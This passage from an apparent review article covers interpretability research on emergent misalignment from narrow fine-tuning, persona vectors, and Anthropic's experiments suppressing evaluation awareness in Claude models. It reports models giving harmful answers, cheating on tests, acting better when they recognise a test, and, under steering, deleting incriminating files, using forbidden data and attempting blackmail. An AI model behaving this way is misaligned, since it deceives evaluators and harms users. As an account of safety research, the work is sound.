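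SHIFT relies on a person's ability to judge features well, but its authors were experts in the method. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied how eight machine-learning researchers and engineers approached a similar task. Seven had never used steering. The participants used SemanticLens, a web-based tool for examining how a model classifies individual images.

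The model was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. In one task, text written over a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job. Participants first saw only the features that had contributed most to each prediction, with labels and example images. They could then form a hypothesis and test it by changing the features' activations:

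*new activation = old activation × (1 + setting)*

A setting of −1 removes the feature, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles it. In one example, removing a feature labelled "woman" tested whether the feature had led the model to predict "nurse" instead of "doctor".

All eight participants corrected both errors. Seven recognised the problem with the written text, and six identified a responsible feature. One participant fixed that error on the fourth attempt without identifying either the problem or the feature. Although this is only one case, it shows directly that someone can find a working fix without a diagnosis.

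Before they could change activations, all eight participants reasoned from associations between features and predictions. Once they could, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six stated a hypothesis first. One said that successfully removing a text feature proved the hypothesis, while another described the link between the slider and the prediction as a correlation. Five pointed out limits of their causal claims without prompting from the interviewer.

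Seven participants tried removing suspect features, which is a test of necessity. Two tried strengthening the features they wanted the model to use, and one of these combined both methods. Strengthening a "banana" feature until the model answers "banana" is much weaker evidence about what caused the original error, because it could work whatever the cause. Labarta and colleagues suggest that the interface may have encouraged removal by ranking features by their contribution to the wrong prediction.

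The participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. Before the causal tests, two said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible. After the tests, six based their trust on how the model responded. Three wanted further evidence, such as results on a full test set or robustness checks. Labarta and colleagues caution that the change may partly reflect practice, because everyone used the two parts of the tool in the same order.

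Seven participants named at least one risk. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and three worried that a correction to one image might not generalise. Two thought that strong changes could damage the model's overall performance. One suggested scoring each change by its effect on the whole model, so that users could weigh a local improvement against any harm to the rest of the model. The "woman" feature shows why such a score is needed, because it was also among the most influential features in the task about written text.

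The tasks were easy, with visible clues to both errors, so the perfect success rate is weak evidence that participants could fix less obvious faults. Labarta and colleagues also don't report any participant removing an equally influential but unrelated feature as a control. It would also be useful to test the same edit on images in which the written text is correct, because a fix that removes too much should make the model perform worse on them.

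## Persona features and misbehaviour learned from narrow fine-tuning

SHIFT removes features that already mislead a classifier. Researchers have also used internal directions to stop a language model from developing emergent misalignment during training. In this fault, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the reported rate of misaligned answers depends strongly on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 fixed in advance.

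Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, which suggests that it was caused by what the code implies about its writer, not the code itself. This difference may not hold in smaller models. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases after training on insecure code and in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

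A model learns to reproduce the style of many consistent characters, called personas, from the text it is first trained on, and some of these personas are malicious. According to the leading diagnosis, fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens the model's internal representation of a malicious persona, because this makes the bad examples easier to predict. The persona's other habits then appear on every subject.

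### A toxic persona feature in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, developed this diagnosis at OpenAI. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about single subjects, such as health or car maintenance, and tested the resulting models on 44 questions. They then looked for the internal change in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
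2. Compare each feature's average activation before and after fine-tuning, and keep the 1,000 that rose most.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activations, and keep the ten that cause the most misaligned answers while at most 10 per cent of answers are incoherent.
4. Interpret the ten features from the texts that activate them most.

The most effective feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts for a chatbot to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

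The size of these effects is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose the features by their effects on the same 44 questions. Another test depends less on this selection and supports the proposed cause without relying on a fix. If the diagnosis is right, the persona should help the model to predict bad advice. Wang and colleagues added the feature to the original model while it processed the training data. The prediction error fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

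The feature also served as an early warning, because its activation rose in two cases where the model gave no misaligned answers on the 44 questions. In the first, only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad. In the second, a version of GPT-4o had been trained to cheat on programming tests, and it was more deceptive in other tests.

But the diagnosis doesn't explain every harmful answer that fine-tuning can cause. Training on some human-written data led to misaligned answers without much activity in the toxic persona feature. These answers were often barely coherent, and Wang and colleagues think they have a different cause.

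### Why adding a persona might prevent a model from learning it

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes two fixes that use a steering vector instead of an autoencoder feature. The researchers computed vectors for traits such as malice and flattery. To test them, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that induced the traits, such as wrong answers to mathematics questions.

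Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait, but also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The other fix, preventative steering, adds the unwanted vector during training and leaves it out afterwards. This limited the trait with little or no loss on MMLU. Anthropic compares it to a vaccine, but the reason it might work is easier to see in terms of what training changes:

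1. Bad training examples are easier to predict when the malicious persona is active.
2. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the prediction error, so it strengthens the persona.
3. If researchers add the persona vector during training, the bad examples are already easier to predict. Strengthening the persona further would bring little improvement, so the weights change less in that direction.
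4. When the researchers remove the vector after training, the persona returns to roughly its original strength.

A small calculation illustrates the idea. Let *w* be the persona strength that the weights produce, starting at 0, and let *s* be the amount researchers add during training. Suppose the bad examples are easiest to predict at a total strength of 1:

*error = (1 − (w + s))²*

Training reduces the error by changing *w*. The table shows the final value of *w*, which is also the persona's strength after the researchers remove *s*.

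| Change during training | Persona strength afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | 1 |
| Add part of the persona (*s* = 0.6) | 0.4 |
| Add all of it (*s* = 1) | 0 |
| Add too much (*s* = 1.5) | −0.5 |
| Subtract it (*s* = −1) | 2 |
| Hold the total at zero | 0 |

In the last row, changing *w* doesn't affect the error, so training doesn't change *w*. The bad examples are still hard to predict, however, and the model won't learn them unless training reduces the error in some other way.

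A rival explanation is regularization. Adding any vector disturbs training, and that disturbance alone may keep the model from learning the trait, much as random region scores worked for HINT and SCR. A random vector of the same size would control for this. Anthropic's article doesn't report that control, but Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used it to test the opposite intervention in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

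They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent, averaged over three training seeds. With random vectors of equal size, it was between 15.5 and 19.4 per cent. Regularization can't easily explain the increase, which the calculation above predicts. This is some of the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because few other explanations would predict that an apparent fix makes the fault worse.

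The random vectors lowered the rate somewhat, so part of the benefit of preventative steering could still come from regularization. Drake and Eberstadt also steered towards the persona during training, but they trained on insecure code, which causes little misalignment in a model of this size, so their experiment provides little evidence about Anthropic's fix. A direct test would add the persona vector and an equally large random vector in separate training runs on the medical data and compare the results.

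### Removing the persona during training

Casademunt and colleagues introduced another fix in 2025, concept ablation fine-tuning. It removes selected directions from the activations throughout training, but not during testing. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder or from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt report that the version with principal components reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) takes a similar approach, blocking autoencoder features during fine-tuning.

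Casademunt and colleagues tested the model without the ablation, so the improvement can't come from blocking the persona while the model answers. But a tenfold reduction doesn't by itself show how much of the training task the model still learned, and if it learned the task less well, it would have had less to generalize.

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any training on bad data. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf then removed the resulting subspace, a set of several directions, during fine-tuning on bad advice.

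| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers | Narrow behaviour learned (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 0.902 |
| Remove persona from activations | 0.0% | 0.000 |
| Remove persona from weight updates | 26.6% | 0.819 |
| Keep only persona in weight updates | 11.5% | 0.507 |

Removing a random subspace of the same rank from the activations left the misalignment rate at 27.5 per cent, so removing just any few directions isn't enough. Nadaf acknowledges that the persona subspace may account for more of the model's activity than the random one, and he didn't run a control matched for this. He did check whether the fix worked by damaging the model's ordinary assistant role, which overlapped with the persona subspace. Misalignment stayed at zero when he left that overlap intact.

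The last column shows the more serious problem. The fix that eliminated broad misalignment also eliminated the bad advice the training was meant to teach, and the intervention that halved the learned behaviour more than halved the misalignment. This pattern fits the persona account if giving reckless advice is itself part of the persona, but it fits equally well if the interventions simply made the model learn less from the training. Only large differences between the rows are informative, because the two experiments on weight updates trained fewer of the model's matrices and had their own baseline of 26.7 per cent.

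Nadaf's measurements can't separate these explanations, because he measured both broad misalignment and the narrow behaviour by judging how aligned the answers were. Anything that generally raised alignment scores would have lowered both measurements. A better test would fine-tune models on insecure code and count vulnerabilities with a separate program. Researchers could then stop ordinary training early, when the model writes insecure code as often as the treated model does. If the treated model is still less misaligned on other subjects than the model stopped early, weaker learning isn't the whole explanation.

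The same question arises for preventative steering. MMLU measures knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, so a stable score doesn't show that the model learned the new task. This matters little if everything in the data is harmful, but a developer who wants the model to learn the useful parts of a partly flawed dataset needs to measure whether it did.

### Whether the persona is gone or only hidden

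A fix can also suppress the symptom researchers measure while leaving the model liable to misbehave in other conditions. Removing the persona from an already misaligned model seems to reduce the misalignment only partly. In Nadaf's model, removing it while the model wrote its answers reduced misalignment by 36 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt removed the corresponding direction from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, and the share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. When they removed random directions instead, the share was about 22 per cent. The persona directions therefore contribute to misalignment in the fine-tuned models, but other parts of these models may also contribute.

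To distinguish removal from suppression, Nadaf measured how easily a fault returns. He edited a model's weights to clear the persona subspace, then added the persona back to the activations in increasing amounts. If the edit had removed the model's capacity for the persona, bringing back misaligned tendencies should have taken a larger amount. It took the same amount as without the edit, and about 97 per cent of the persona direction measured in the edited model lay inside the subspace he had supposedly cleared. A prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected also brought the tendencies back.

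These results count against that kind of weight edit, but not necessarily against fixes applied during training. Preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning need the same test, including on prompts that resemble the bad training data, because a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary questions may still misbehave on those prompts.

### Fixes that use no interpretation

Some of the simplest fixes don't require finding a persona. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on correct examples. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well despite being on a different subject, leaving 0.5 per cent misaligned.

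The persona account can explain this if good examples weaken the persona that bad examples strengthened. But the toxic persona feature didn't return to its original level after training on health advice, even though misalignment had almost disappeared. Perhaps the remaining activity was too weak to affect the answers, or the new training worked partly through another mechanism. To find out, researchers could hold the feature in the repaired model at the level it had in the misaligned model and see whether the harmful answers return.

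After 180 steps of further training, some kinds of misbehaviour still hadn't returned to normal on a broader set of tests. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the generalization, while training on the original subject comes closer to reversing what the model learned.

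Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the bad training data instead. The prompt might ask for insecure code, so that writing it no longer implies anything unusual about the model's character. Researchers then test the model without that request. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75 per cent to zero and made the model's code more coherent.

The explanation may be the same as for preventative steering, with the prompt, rather than a vector, supplying the persona. Nadaf tested part of this idea by measuring how strongly the first training step pushes the model towards misaligned answers. An inoculation prompt reduced the push, and a scrambled prompt of the same length reduced it about a tenth as much. He didn't train the model to the end to check whether the difference lasted.

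A simpler account, with no internal persona, also predicts that inoculation prompting will work. On this account, the model learns to misbehave when asked, and training does not teach it to misbehave otherwise. If so, a similar request could bring the misbehaviour back, which is the kind of hidden fault that Nadaf's test is meant to detect.

The success of these fixes therefore doesn't refute the persona diagnosis, but it does make the interpretability-based fixes weaker evidence for it. If many changes to the training data work, including good health advice and an extra sentence in the prompt, a working fix is only modest evidence for any one explanation. Orgad and colleagues' practical standard also requires interpretability-based fixes to do better than these simple alternatives, and they don't always. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further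 training on harmless data reduced misalignment in Gemma3-4B more than steering did, although considerable misalignment remained after both.

### Steering with the change that fine-tuning made

Researchers can also test the diagnosis by reproducing the fault instead of removing it. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, without choosing a persona or labelling the direction. They ran the same coding requests through a model before and after fine-tuning, then added the average difference in activations to the original model at two to four layers. The table shows how often three of their six models gave coherent, harmful responses to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests.

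| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.4% |

As a control, Cao and colleagues built a vector the same way from a Qwen3.5-27B model fine-tuned on secure code. This vector produced no harmful responses. But they didn't scale it to the length of the other vector, so it may have had less effect partly because it was shorter. The model fine-tuned on secure code itself gave harmful responses to 9.9 per cent of the requests, and its vector didn't reproduce this behaviour.

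The strength of the steering is another reason for caution, because the vectors in the table were three times their natural size, the average change from fine-tuning. In a separate test across 16 layers, Cao and colleagues added the vector to Qwen3.5-27B at its natural size, and only one of 313 responses was harmful, compared with about 62 from the fine-tuned model. At five times the natural size, no responses were harmful, because almost none were coherent. As with the function vectors that Shih and colleagues studied, a strong vector can produce the behaviour without recreating how the model normally produces it.

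StrongREJECT also tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas the questions that Betley and colleagues used test whether it produces harmful ideas when asked about something innocent. A vector that weakened refusals would score highly on StrongREJECT even if it had nothing to do with a malicious persona. The results are good evidence that a shift learned from one narrow task can have broad effects, but weaker evidence that this shift is a persona.

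### One persona or several

If emergent misalignment had a single internal cause, the directions that different researchers find should largely agree. The evidence is mixed. Nadaf found that the persona subspaces for four subjects overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. But random subspaces are a weak control, since subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801. The persona subspace lay mostly outside the style subspace, so it isn't just a measure of tone.

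Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement between the directions they took from models trained on bad code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar, so they corrected for this. For financial and sports advice, the correction reduced the similarity from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected similarity between any two subjects was 0.27, for code and medicine. Directions from repeated training on code alone had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Nadaf studied a smaller model and derived his subspaces from descriptions of a speaker, not from misaligned answers, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other.

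Work with autoencoder features also suggests several causes. The ten features Wang and colleagues selected had related but distinct directions, and their effects differed. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. Most of the features that changed had no apparent connection to alignment.

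Steering with a direction that has little to do with malice can also partially fix misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama-3.3-70B model that gave misaligned answers 40.7 per cent of the time after training on risky financial advice. Steering it with an honesty vector from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another. This result is compatible with the diagnosis if a lack of honesty is part of the malicious persona. But we can't tell from a drop in misalignment after steering which direction training had changed.

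Whether there is one persona or several affects how widely a fix will work. Drake and Eberstadt took the direction found with insecure code and removed it from the model trained on bad medical advice. The model's misalignment didn't fall, although removing the direction found in that model itself cut it by more than half. So a developer who finds a persona direction with one dataset has to test the fix on models trained on other kinds of bad data before relying on it more widely.

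## Suppressing test recognition in Claude models

The experiments on emergent misalignment relied on models' answers to test questions. Such answers are informative only if a model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. A capable model may recognise that a scenario is artificial and behave well for that reason, in which case its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave after release.

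Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in September 2025, shows why this is a practical concern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes 100 honeypot prompts, invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant can delete evidence of its misconduct during a maintenance window when the system doesn't log deletions. Sonnet 4.5 didn't misbehave on any of the prompts, while the older Claude Sonnet 4 did on about 11 per cent. But more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

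The diagnosis is that an internal representation of being tested causes some of the models' good behaviour. Anthropic tested this by suppressing the representation and checking whether misbehaviour rose. But the intervention could increase misbehaviour either by revealing an existing fault or by creating a new one.

### How Anthropic found the vectors

Anthropic compared the activity of sparse autoencoder features in an early training snapshot and in the final model. On tests of misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had risen most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the rise could not come from the model's own remarks about tests. They then assembled 14 vectors:

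- Four features whose activity had risen, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".
- Six features found less systematically, such as "living in a simulation or dream".
- Four contrast vectors, each the difference between the final activations on two short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

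Changes in other features suggested a different explanation for the good scores. Features for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and for descriptions of misaligned AIs had become less active on the honeypots, which Anthropic takes as a sign of genuine improvement.

The researchers also looked for recognition that the model doesn't put into words. They exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model when choosing each word:

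*amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)*

If a word scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, an α of 1 raises its score to 3. Changing the scores this way made the model mention tests more often, including in a scenario where ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not. The tendency was therefore already present in Sonnet 4.5's word scores, even when it did not show in the text.

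### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

Anthropic subtracted one vector at a time from the activations at every token. The researchers adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the text, and discarded garbled answers.

| Test | Mentions a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
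| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, all the vectors reduced how often the model mentioned a test, but only some led to misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic subtracted ten random features of the same length as the chosen features. Subtracting the random features reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions.

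This counts against the simplest objection, that any large change to the activations makes the model misbehave. It is also a better control than the random features in SHIFT, because subtracting a fixed vector changes the activations even where a random feature would be inactive. But ten random vectors is a small sample. If one random vector in ten could cause misaligned actions, a sample of ten would still have about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none of them. The contrast vectors also varied in length, and Anthropic ran no controls matched to their lengths.

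Suppressing test recognition had a larger effect on an earlier snapshot of the model, which mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved without steering. Almost every vector reduced the snapshot's mentions of tests to zero, and in some cases its rate of misaligned actions rose above Sonnet 4's. If test recognition had accounted for all of the later improvement, suppressing it should have made the final model about as bad as the snapshot. It didn't, so Anthropic concludes that the final model had also improved in other ways.

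In automated audits, another model leads Claude through an invented situation over several turns. During these audits, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of misbehaviour. The strongest effects were well outside the range for random features of the same strength. Sonnet 4.5 mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

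These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's behaviour, but not whether the model normally uses them. Anthropic therefore ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each honeypot prompt without steering. Among the runs that never mentioned a test, the activity of the four rising features distinguished aligned from misaligned behaviour slightly better than chance, even when the researchers measured it on the prompt alone. This is modest evidence that the features affect behaviour in unsteered runs, though prompts that seem more artificial may also differ in how much they tempt the model to misbehave.

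### Smaller effects in later models

Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on prompts that resembled honeypots, but left them out when training Claude Opus 4.5 later in 2025. When Anthropic repeated the suppression test on Opus 4.5, it gave every vector the same length, a quarter of the average size of the activations at the middle layer, so the random features were a length-matched control for the contrast vectors too.

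In the automated audits, suppression typically made Opus 4.5 mention tests less and misbehave modestly more. Random features had similar but weaker effects, and Anthropic concludes that some, but probably not all, of the rise in misbehaviour came from pushing the activations outside their normal range. Scores on two tests of agent misbehaviour did not change. Blackmail attempts rose slightly with some of the vectors but not with random ones.

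The results were also mixed on tests of flattery and of whether the model helps to deceive users. Several vectors made behaviour worse, some made it better, and random vectors sometimes had effects of similar size. These results suggest that suppression had little effect on misbehaviour in Opus 4.5, but they don't show that it had none.

Anthropic also tested whether Opus 4.5 was deliberately doing badly on biology questions. Suppressing test recognition did not significantly change its scores. This result also suggests that steering at this strength did not broadly damage the model, or at least not its knowledge of biology.

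Anthropic ran the suppression test again for its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of that report, *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes its finding of "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour and notes that the model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about a later model, arguing that Anthropic underestimates test recognition and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down.

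### Three explanations for a rise in misbehaviour

One explanation is that the model had behaved better because it recognised the test, and would behave worse if it took the scenario to be real. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so this explanation does not require a plan to deceive.

Another possibility is general damage to the model. When Anthropic suppressed one contrast vector, Sonnet 4.5 deleted the incriminating files in the maintenance-window scenario without writing any reasoning about whether to do so. Unsteered models rarely misbehave this way on such prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning.

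Finally, the vector may represent caution or ethical restraint as well as test recognition. Suppose a vector of length one consists of 0.8 units of test recognition and 0.6 units of restraint, at right angles to each other. Subtracting ten times this vector removes 8 units of recognition and 6 units of restraint. The loss of restraint would make the model misbehave more even if it had never behaved differently in tests.

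The three explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Random vectors that disturb the model equally | Suppression on tasks the model takes to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Test recognition restrained the model | Little effect | Little effect, because there is no recognition to remove |
| Steering damages the model | Similar rise in misbehaviour | Misbehaviour rises |
| The vector also carries caution | Little effect | Misbehaviour rises |

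Random vectors can therefore help rule out general damage, but they can't distinguish lost test recognition from lost caution. Anthropic considers lost caution less likely because the contrast prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the texts that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. This argument is weaker for the "fake or suspicious content" feature, which makes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely and so could help a model notice wrongdoing as well as tests.

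In one audit with this feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on personal data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the data policy. The model understood the rule, so it didn't break it through misunderstanding. Weaker restraint could explain the behaviour as easily as the loss of test recognition could.

Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in only 10 per cent of the financial-crime scenarios, so these come closest to tasks it took to be real, though it may have recognised the rest as tests without saying so. Suppression caused no misbehaviour in these scenarios, which is slight evidence against the explanation that it causes misbehaviour by making the model less cautious.

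Feature labels can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that a feature for test awareness in Opus 4.6 was active when the model was stuck on a task that seemed impossible, such as querying an empty database or proving a false theorem. Suppressing such a feature might make a model less likely to notice that a task is broken.

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, finds a comparable problem in Anthropic's work on emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview. Steering with a vector for paranoia made the model stop and think before destructive actions, but so did steering with a vector for perfectionism, which is not an emotion. Peiris suggests that both vectors may make the model represent its situation as one that calls for care. A test-recognition vector might work the same way, in which case subtracting it would make the model less careful.

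### Models whose behaviour outside tests is known

Nobody knows how Claude would behave if it took every honeypot to be real, so nobody can check whether suppressing test recognition produces that behavior. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training models to behave one way in tests and another in deployment. Anthropic used their prompts to build two of the contrast vectors for Opus 4.5.

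In Hua and colleagues' main example, the model learned to add type hints to Python code in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are notes on what kind of data each variable holds. Steering the model away from test recognition made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Hua and colleagues computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not have encoded the new habit directly.

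Their work also helps distinguish between the explanations. Type hints have nothing to do with ethics, so a loss of caution would not explain why they disappeared. Damage might make a model omit them, but it would not produce test behaviour on deployment prompts, as steering in the opposite direction did. This is good evidence that a contrast vector can suppress test recognition itself.

But the habit was designed to depend on test recognition, whereas the experiment has to establish whether Claude's behaviour does. A vector that works on a trained habit could also leave some test recognition in place in a more capable model. A small change in misbehaviour after suppression therefore doesn't prove that the model behaves the same way outside tests.

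### Why equal length is not equal disturbance

Anthropic's random control vectors had the same length as the test-recognition vectors. But vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because later layers are sensitive to some directions and respond very little to others. If later layers were more sensitive to the test-recognition vectors, the random vectors might have seemed harmless only because they disturbed the model less.

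Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, correct for this by matching how much each vector changes the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. They measure the change with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

*off-target KL divergence = average over unrelated prompts of KL(original predictions ‖ steered predictions)*

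If a model originally gives two words a probability of 50 per cent each and steering changes this to 71 and 29 per cent, the divergence is about 0.1. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector until its off-target divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small changes, a simple approximation shows why length is a poor guide:

*divergence ≈ ½ × strength² × sensitivity of the predictions to that direction*

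If the sensitivity is 4 for one direction and 0.01 for another, the first causes 400 times as much divergence at equal strength. Reaching a divergence of 0.1 requires a strength of about 0.22 for the first direction and about 4.5 for the second.

Luo and colleagues set the strength using only unrelated prompts, so they could not tune it to favour the behaviour they wanted to see. But two vectors that disturb unrelated text equally may still disturb the test prompts by different amounts.

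### An anti-sycophancy vector against three kinds of control

Luo and colleagues applied the method to a steering vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with a user who is wrong. They built the vector by subtracting activations within pairs of opposite answers and averaging the differences. On 128 questions, it shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers by an average of 4.23 in the intended direction.

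They compared it with 320 vectors of each of three kinds:

- Isotropic vectors point in completely random directions.
- Subspace vectors point in random directions among the eight along which the activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized vectors use the same pairs of answers, but reverse each difference with probability one half before averaging.

Cosine measures how closely a control's direction matches that of the original vector, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The p-values are adjusted for the three comparisons, and the researchers set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance.

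| Control | Controls with a larger effect | p-value | Controls with cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The vector therefore beat the isotropic and subspace controls but not the sign-randomized ones. The last column shows why this failure doesn't imply that the labels on the answers hardly mattered, even though it resembles the HINT result, in which random image regions worked as well as human ones.

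Reversing some of the differences can leave much of the original direction intact, as an invented example shows. Suppose four pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose average is (3, 0). Reversing only the last gives an average of (1.5, 0.5), which is about half as long but has a cosine of 0.95 with the original. Scaling this control to match the original vector's strength restores the lost length and makes it nearly a copy of that vector.

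The four sign-randomized vectors that beat the original were all close to it in direction, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. If the original direction represents the intended concept, vectors that point almost the same way should work too, so their success is not evidence against that interpretation. The failed test means only that the researchers did not show that the original vector was better than this set of controls.

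Collecting more pairs would not necessarily solve the problem. Luo and colleagues show that the typical overlap depends mainly on how much of each pair's difference lies along the average direction:

*expected spread of the cosines ≈ typical size of the differences along the average direction ÷ typical total size of the differences*

In the example, this ratio is 3 ÷ √10, or 0.95. For the audited vector it was 0.61, close to the measured spread of 0.58. The spread for isotropic vectors was 0.014. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the spread for sign-randomized vectors was at least 0.44.

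The p-value is still valid when there is overlap. The test assumes that, if the intended concept made no difference, either answer in a pair was equally likely to be the positive one. Luo and colleagues keep their original verdict but recommend publishing the cosines with it so that readers can see what the control could rule out.

The vector also failed a stricter test: it did not beat any of the three kinds of control on the questions where its effect was weakest. But nobody had measured how often this test would detect a vector that works, so the failure is hard to interpret.

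### What beating a random direction leaves open

The isotropic controls had an average effect of 1.12, about a quarter of the vector's, so even an arbitrary disturbance moved the model somewhat in the intended direction. But reversing the vector produced an effect of −3.90. General damage can't easily explain this, because its effect should not change sign when the vector is reversed.

Yet a direction can work well without being very similar to the vector. When Luo and colleagues pooled all 960 controls, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector had 73 per cent of its effect on average. Almost all isotropic vectors have a cosine similarity near zero, so a direction for a related concept could beat them too. Beating them therefore does not show that the vector has the right label.

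An anti-sycophancy vector might instead make a model more likely to disagree in general. Luo and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 64 facts that the user stated either wrongly or correctly, and scored each model's answers in two ways. The vector improved all four scores when the user was wrong but lowered three of them when the user was right, as a vector for disagreement would.

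The fourth, for one of the Qwen scores, showed no such harm. When people rated free-form answers instead, the results reversed. DeepSeek's vector raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points when users were mistaken and did no clear harm when they were correct. Qwen's vector brought no reliable gain.

### Vectors that passed

A test that every vector fails would be uninformative, so Luo and colleagues also tried vectors they expected to pass. One that made a model continue English text in French beat all three kinds of control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on average and where its effect was weakest. A vector for less toxic language, which they expected to do less well, passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen.

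These tests used 512 items and 999 controls of each kind, and reversed exactly half of the differences in every block of 16. The three passes show that the full test can be passed, but none of them held up under a further check that allowed for the answers in a pair being not quite interchangeable.

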